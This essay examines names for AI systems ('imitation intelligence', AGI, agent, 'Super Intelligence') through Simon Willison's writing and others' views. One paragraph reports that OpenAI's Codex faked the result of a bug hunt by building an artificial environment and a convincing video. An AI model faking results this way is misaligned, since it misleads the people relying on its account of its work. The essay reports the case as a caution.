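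*Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026) attributes the next change to Claude Fable 5 in June. Willison wrote that models like this can solve a problem "with brute force" if the user can define a goal and provide the necessary tools. His best example was finding the source of a beep in a room full of unpacked boxes, which came too rarely to trace by ear. *Locating the source of a mysterious beep with Claude* (Willison, 2026) describes how Claude built a system that used five phones, tablets and laptops as microphones.

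Sound travels about 34 cm in a millisecond, so the difference in arrival times shows how much closer the beep is to one device than to another. The software lines up the recordings by having one device play a chirp after each beep. The system placed the beep to within about 40 cm, and in a pile of boxes there Willison found an old carbon monoxide detector that needed new batteries. The devices could not locate one another well by sound, so he had to ask for a way to drag them to their rough positions on a map.

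Early in the project Claude found and read a 2007 paper on measuring distances between devices with sound, and the design drew on it. This is imitation in the sense of reproducing a method, but the training-data rule would have been little use to Willison here, because Claude could look up the method whether or not it was in the training data. Willison also did less of the work himself. He had run the counter program, noticed that it wasn't counting and fixed the bug, whereas with the beep Claude could watch the system running and change the software on all five devices while he mostly sat by the laptop chatting with it.

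Willison's views about games changed even faster. In August he found that a game built by Fable 5 played poorly and one built by GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was dull after 90 seconds. In September he told a conference that people still had a role in making games fun. Less than a month later he told Claude Opus 5.5 to make his strategy game "a LOT more fun", and it spent 12 hours testing and rebalancing the game. He found the result deeply entertaining and wrote that Opus 5.5 was the first model he had used that "appeared to understand fun". This is one player's opinion of his own game, but it shows that the model could improve something without an automatic check for the right answer.

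These reports come from an enthusiast with decades of experience, and other people's results may be worse. *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island* describes how Luu asked OpenAI's Codex in 2025 to find the change that had caused a bug. Codex produced a convincing video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. When Luu tried to reproduce this by hand, he found that Codex had built an artificial environment to fake the result. Willison's tip that running code exposes errors is much less useful if the user relies on the model's account of what happened.

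### Whether he still insists on code he can explain

By November 2026, Willison doubted that he would ever go back to typing most of his code by hand. He writes in *408 posts tagged “ai-assisted-programming”* that coding agents now propose most of the changes to his projects. This makes it harder to follow the "golden rule" for production-quality work that he described in March 2025, which was that for any piece of code, he had to be able to explain "exactly what it does".

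Willison (2026), in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, admitted in May that he no longer reviewed every line that agents wrote, even for production. He trusted Claude Code to get a simple database query right, but felt guilty about not reading the code. He compared this to relying on another team's image-resizing service, whose code he would read only if something went wrong. But he acknowledged that a team has a reputation to protect and Claude Code doesn't. Each time unread code turns out to be fine, he becomes more likely to trust the agent when he shouldn't.

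He didn't withdraw the rule in that post, and an experienced engineer could probably explain a simple query reasonably well without reading it. But nobody can be sure *exactly* what unread code does, so he no longer follows the rule as he stated it in 2025. He now relies partly on evidence from use. He prefers software that someone has used every day for two weeks to software with beautiful documentation and tests, since an agent can now produce those in half an hour. Luu goes further and reports better quality from heavy testing with no code review than from any process that relies on review.

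Testing can catch faults, but it doesn't give the programmer the understanding that the old rule required. Willison still thinks that understanding is essential. He said on *Lenny's Podcast* (Willison, 2026) that his engineering skills let him work so fast with agents, and that he has trouble imagining a non-specialist producing software that is good for other people to use. If he is right, passcod's worry from 2024 is still serious, because beginners who leave the code to agents may never learn the skills Willison relies on to direct them.

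## How the phrase compares with AGI, agents and other names

"Imitation intelligence" describes where a model's behavior comes from. "AGI" describes how much a system can do, and "agent" describes how programmers have connected a model to other software. Checking whether each name fits therefore requires different evidence.

| Name | What it describes | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation intelligence | The source of the behavior | How developers trained the model |
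| AGI | The level of ability | What the system can do, compared with people |
| Agent | An arrangement of software | The program around the model |

The same system can fit the names "imitation intelligence", "agent" and "AGI". When Claude tracked down the beep among Willison's boxes, it used coding skills that came largely from code people had written, and it ran tools in a loop until it reached a goal. The same model can do so many other things that some people would call it AGI. Choosing among these names is partly a matter of whether to emphasize where the system's skills came from, how it works or how much it can do.

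Whether "imitation" rules out AGI depends on how AGI is defined. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, listed several definitions in a 2026 essay. One of OpenAI's two definitions covers highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than humans. How those systems learned doesn't matter under that definition. François Chollet defines AGI as a system that can efficiently pick up new skills outside its training data, which a pure imitator couldn't do. Anyone who says that LLMs can't be AGI *because* they imitate needs a definition like Chollet's.

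### Telling people it is "not AGI"

In January 2024, Willison suggested telling people that "ChatGPT isn't AGI, like in the movies". He admitted that AGI was "infuriatingly hard to define" but considered the vagueness an advantage here. He thought the statement was indisputably accurate.

The vagueness of "AGI" helped because ChatGPT fell short of nearly everyone's idea of it, so people could agree it wasn't AGI without choosing a definition. Toner's essay explains why this stopped working. She compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud of related ideas. From far away the differences hardly matter, but the best systems are now inside the cloud, meeting some definitions and falling well short of others.

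Toner blames this on the systems' uneven abilities. If AI had progressed smoothly from preschooler level to PhD level, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Instead, serious people announced in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI had arrived, while others still thought it was a decade or more away. She advises people to name the milestone they mean, such as AI that fully automates AI research, or AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips.

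The novelist and programmer Robin Sloan argued in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)* (2026) that AGI has already arrived, and that the important word in the name is "general". Earlier landmark systems each did one thing, such as playing Go or predicting the shapes of proteins. Sloan dates AGI to a 2020 paper in which OpenAI researchers reported that GPT-3 did better on a wide range of language tasks than models trained specifically for them. He thinks that if those researchers had seen the models of 2026 back then, they would have said that this was obviously AGI.

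Sloan also argues strategically that as long as the goal keeps receding, AI companies can promise that utopia is near and ask for a bit more money and electricity. If the public declares the goal reached, the companies have to talk about the technology they have already released. He concedes that the models have no access to most of the physical world and struggle with unfamiliar puzzles that people solve in minutes, but he doesn't think a system has to do everything to be general.

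Sloan is right about breadth, but he equates it with AGI by leaving out the comparison with human ability, which was central to the definition Willison used in 2024. GPT-3 was general in Sloan's sense and still far worse than people at most things, so he and Willison could both be right about it. This supports Toner's case more than Sloan's, because "not AGI" now conveys little if one careful writer dates AGI to 2020 and others expect it in the 2030s.

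"Imitation intelligence" has the advantage of describing how models are trained, so it doesn't become false just because they get better. But changes in training can make it less accurate, as happened when companies began rewarding models for correct results.

### What an agent adds to a model

Willison told his PyCon audience that people who get excited about "agents and fancy terms like that" are only talking about tool calling in a loop. The loop ends when the model writes an answer instead of requesting another tool call.

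In Willison's example, the task is to multiply the population of France by 352. A Wikipedia search supplied the population as of January 2024, and a calculator supplied the product. The model produced the search query, picked the right number out of the page and set up the multiplication.

The method a system like this uses could well be imitation, since people have written down many examples of looking up a figure and then doing a sum. But GPT-4o could not have learned a January 2024 population figure in training, because a leaderboard that Willison showed in the same talk listed its knowledge as ending in October 2023. The arithmetic was also real, because a calculator did the multiplication. Willison's later claim that everything the models do imitates their training data is therefore more plausible for a model on its own than for a model with tools.

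However, tools only fix the steps they carry out. Willison said 64 million when he described the example aloud, although his slide had 68.4 million. If the model had made the same mistake, the calculator would have multiplied the wrong number correctly and returned 22,528,000,000.

Patterns learned in training can also lead a model to misread new information. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy said that coding agents kept misunderstanding nanochat, a project of his with unusual code, because they had "too much memory from all the typical ways of doing things". The error is much like the one in the surgeon riddle, except that these agents could read and run the code in front of them. The problem is probably less common now, because Karpathy was speaking a month before the release of the models that, in Willison's account, made coding agents dependable.

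### How Willison came to accept "agent"

Willison avoided the word "agent" for a long time because everyone seemed to mean something different by it. He once gathered 211 definitions on Twitter and had Google's Gemini sort them into 13 groups. *19 posts tagged "agent-definitions"* records how his attitude changed. In May 2025 he attended an Anthropic conference where every talk used "agents" dozens of times without a useful definition, until Anthropic's Hannah Moran defined them as "models using tools in a loop". He wrote that he could live with that, but in August he was still calling the word "infuriatingly vague".

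The next month he gave in and settled on a definition in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025): "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The definition includes a goal because the loop has to stop at some point. He considered adding that a user sets the goal, but left this out because one model can set a goal for another. He also didn't require long-term memory, since developers can provide it as another tool.

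This is nearly the same description he had given dismissively at PyCon. He changed his mind about the word because enough developers had come to mean the same thing by it, though his view of the software stayed much the same. He thinks jargon is only useful when people share a definition, which they never did for "imitation intelligence".

OpenAI was the biggest source of confusion about the word "agent" that Willison knew of. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described agents as systems that "can do work for you independently", and the company's press material in October 2025 used almost the same words. OpenAI had also released a product called "ChatGPT agent", which operates a web browser, and a toolkit for developers that came much closer to Willison's definition.

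Independence is a matter of degree, and it doesn't show how a system works. A spam filter works independently on its user's behalf, but few people would call it an agent. A coding tool that asks permission before every command isn't very independent, yet it fits Willison's definition. His definition is better for developers because they can check it by looking at the program, but it is less useful to a customer who wants to know how much supervision the product needs.

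Willison's least favorite definition of an agent was a replacement for human staff. In September 2025 he called such agents science fiction, mainly because software can't take responsibility for what it does. A month later Karpathy said that agents would take about a decade, when Willison had just accepted 2025 as the year of agents. They disagreed much less about the technology than those dates suggest, because Karpathy meant something like an employee who keeps learning on the job, and Willison agreed that this wasn't about to happen.

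### Autocomplete, parrots and ghosts

"Spicy autocomplete" emphasizes that a model produces text by predicting tokens. It describes the output accurately but leaves out the computation behind the predictions, such as choosing a rhyme before writing the line. It also fits agents poorly, because much of an agent's text comes from tools.

The linguist Emily Bender and three co-authors introduced "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means involving chance, in a 2021 paper about the dangers of large language models. They claimed that a model stitches together pieces of language according to how they tend to combine, without reference to meaning. The name is a useful warning that readers tend to find meaning in fluent text whether or not it is there. But a parrot repeats what it has heard, so the name suggests copying content, which is hard to reconcile with a model that disproved a conjecture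 of Erdős. "Imitation intelligence" is milder, since Willison used it while insisting that the models were useful.

Karpathy's comparison is the closest to Willison's. He said that AI companies are building "ghosts or spirits" rather than animals, because the models are trained to imitate people and what people have put on the internet, whereas evolution shaped animal brains. He still called the result "a different kind of intelligence", so someone can accept nearly everything Willison said about imitation without concluding that the models lack intelligence. Karpathy also thought that developers could make the models more like animals over time.

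In the same keynote, Willison proposed "transformative AI" as an alternative to "generative AI", which he disliked because it suggests tools for generating junk. He thought the most interesting uses involve giving a model a large amount of text and having it extract data or answer questions, which also makes invented answers less likely. The name emphasizes what users do with a model. It doesn't fit his own "AI" counter very well, because ChatGPT generated that program from a few short requests. People who forecast AI progress were also already using "transformative AI" for systems that would change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

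Some social scientists call LLMs a "social technology", like markets and bureaucracies, which also condense a lot of information about people into a form others can use. In this view, someone who uses a chatbot deals indirectly with the many people who wrote its training text. "Imitation" also refers to those people, but only as a source of patterns. "Social technology" emphasizes how the system changes relations between authors, users and institutions, though it doesn't help predict whether a model can solve a given puzzle.

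### What the "Super Intelligence" order requires

The US government's new name for AI, "super intelligence", emphasizes ability, but the government applies it to far more systems than the term describes. On 29 September, President Trump signed executive order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). He had told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, then let his social media followers choose between two names. Stanciuc reported that "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes and that the order cites no other consultation.

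According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), federal agencies must use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in new letters, websites, reports, policy documents and other official communications, as far as the law permits. Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old wording. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had to draft a definition of SI for Congress, within 60 days according to Stanciuc. Wiley warned that federal wording could diverge from the terms in state laws and international standards.

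SI keeps AI's broad legal definition until Congress acts, so the term "Super Intelligence" now officially covers even spam filters. People in the field normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities, as Giella noted. Toner recommended the same word for AI far more capable than today's, because that idea was still so distant that its fuzziness didn't matter. A reader who finds "SI" in a federal document now has to work out which meaning applies. On 4 December Trump called the new name "a much more accurate term", although he added that the technology might sometimes be "too super".

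Willison came across the order's effects while updating a chart of how many businesses use AI. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), he wrote that he looked for the question about AI in the survey's latest data file and found one about SI instead. He called the order asinine and laughed at the survey's new examples, among them "virtual SI agents for customer service". More seriously, he asked whether the new wording would change the results.

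### Whether a name changes what people believe

Willison wanted a better name for AI to give users a better mental model, so his argument for "imitation intelligence" depends on names affecting how people think about the technology. Some experimental evidence suggests that they do. In 2022 the psychologist Markus Langer and colleagues published two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, that varied only the term for systems that make or support decisions, using terms such as "algorithm", "artificial intelligence" and "computer program". The term affected how complex participants thought the systems were and how they evaluated them, including how much they trusted them.

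This makes it plausible that "imitation intelligence" would lower people's expectations. It wouldn't necessarily help them judge the models more accurately, since someone can trust a system less and still be wrong about which tasks it will fail. The effect may also wear off, because regular use gives people much better evidence of what the models can do than the name does.

The Census survey is a weak test of the label because its new question also gives the old name, which Willison hoped would prevent confusion. The survey otherwise resembles a large experiment on the same question. It goes to 200,000 businesses at a time, and the first firms to see "Super Intelligence" had seen the "Artificial Intelligence" wording twelve weeks earlier.

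AI use was also rising quickly. In Willison's chart, the share of firms with at least 250 employees that reported using AI rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October, so a small effect of the new name would be hard to tell apart from growth. An earlier change to the question had a much more obvious effect. About 12% of these firms said yes in September 2025, when the Bureau asked about AI in "producing goods or services". In November it began asking about any business function. To isolate the effect of "Super Intelligence", the Bureau would have had to randomly assign firms to the old or new wording in the same weeks.
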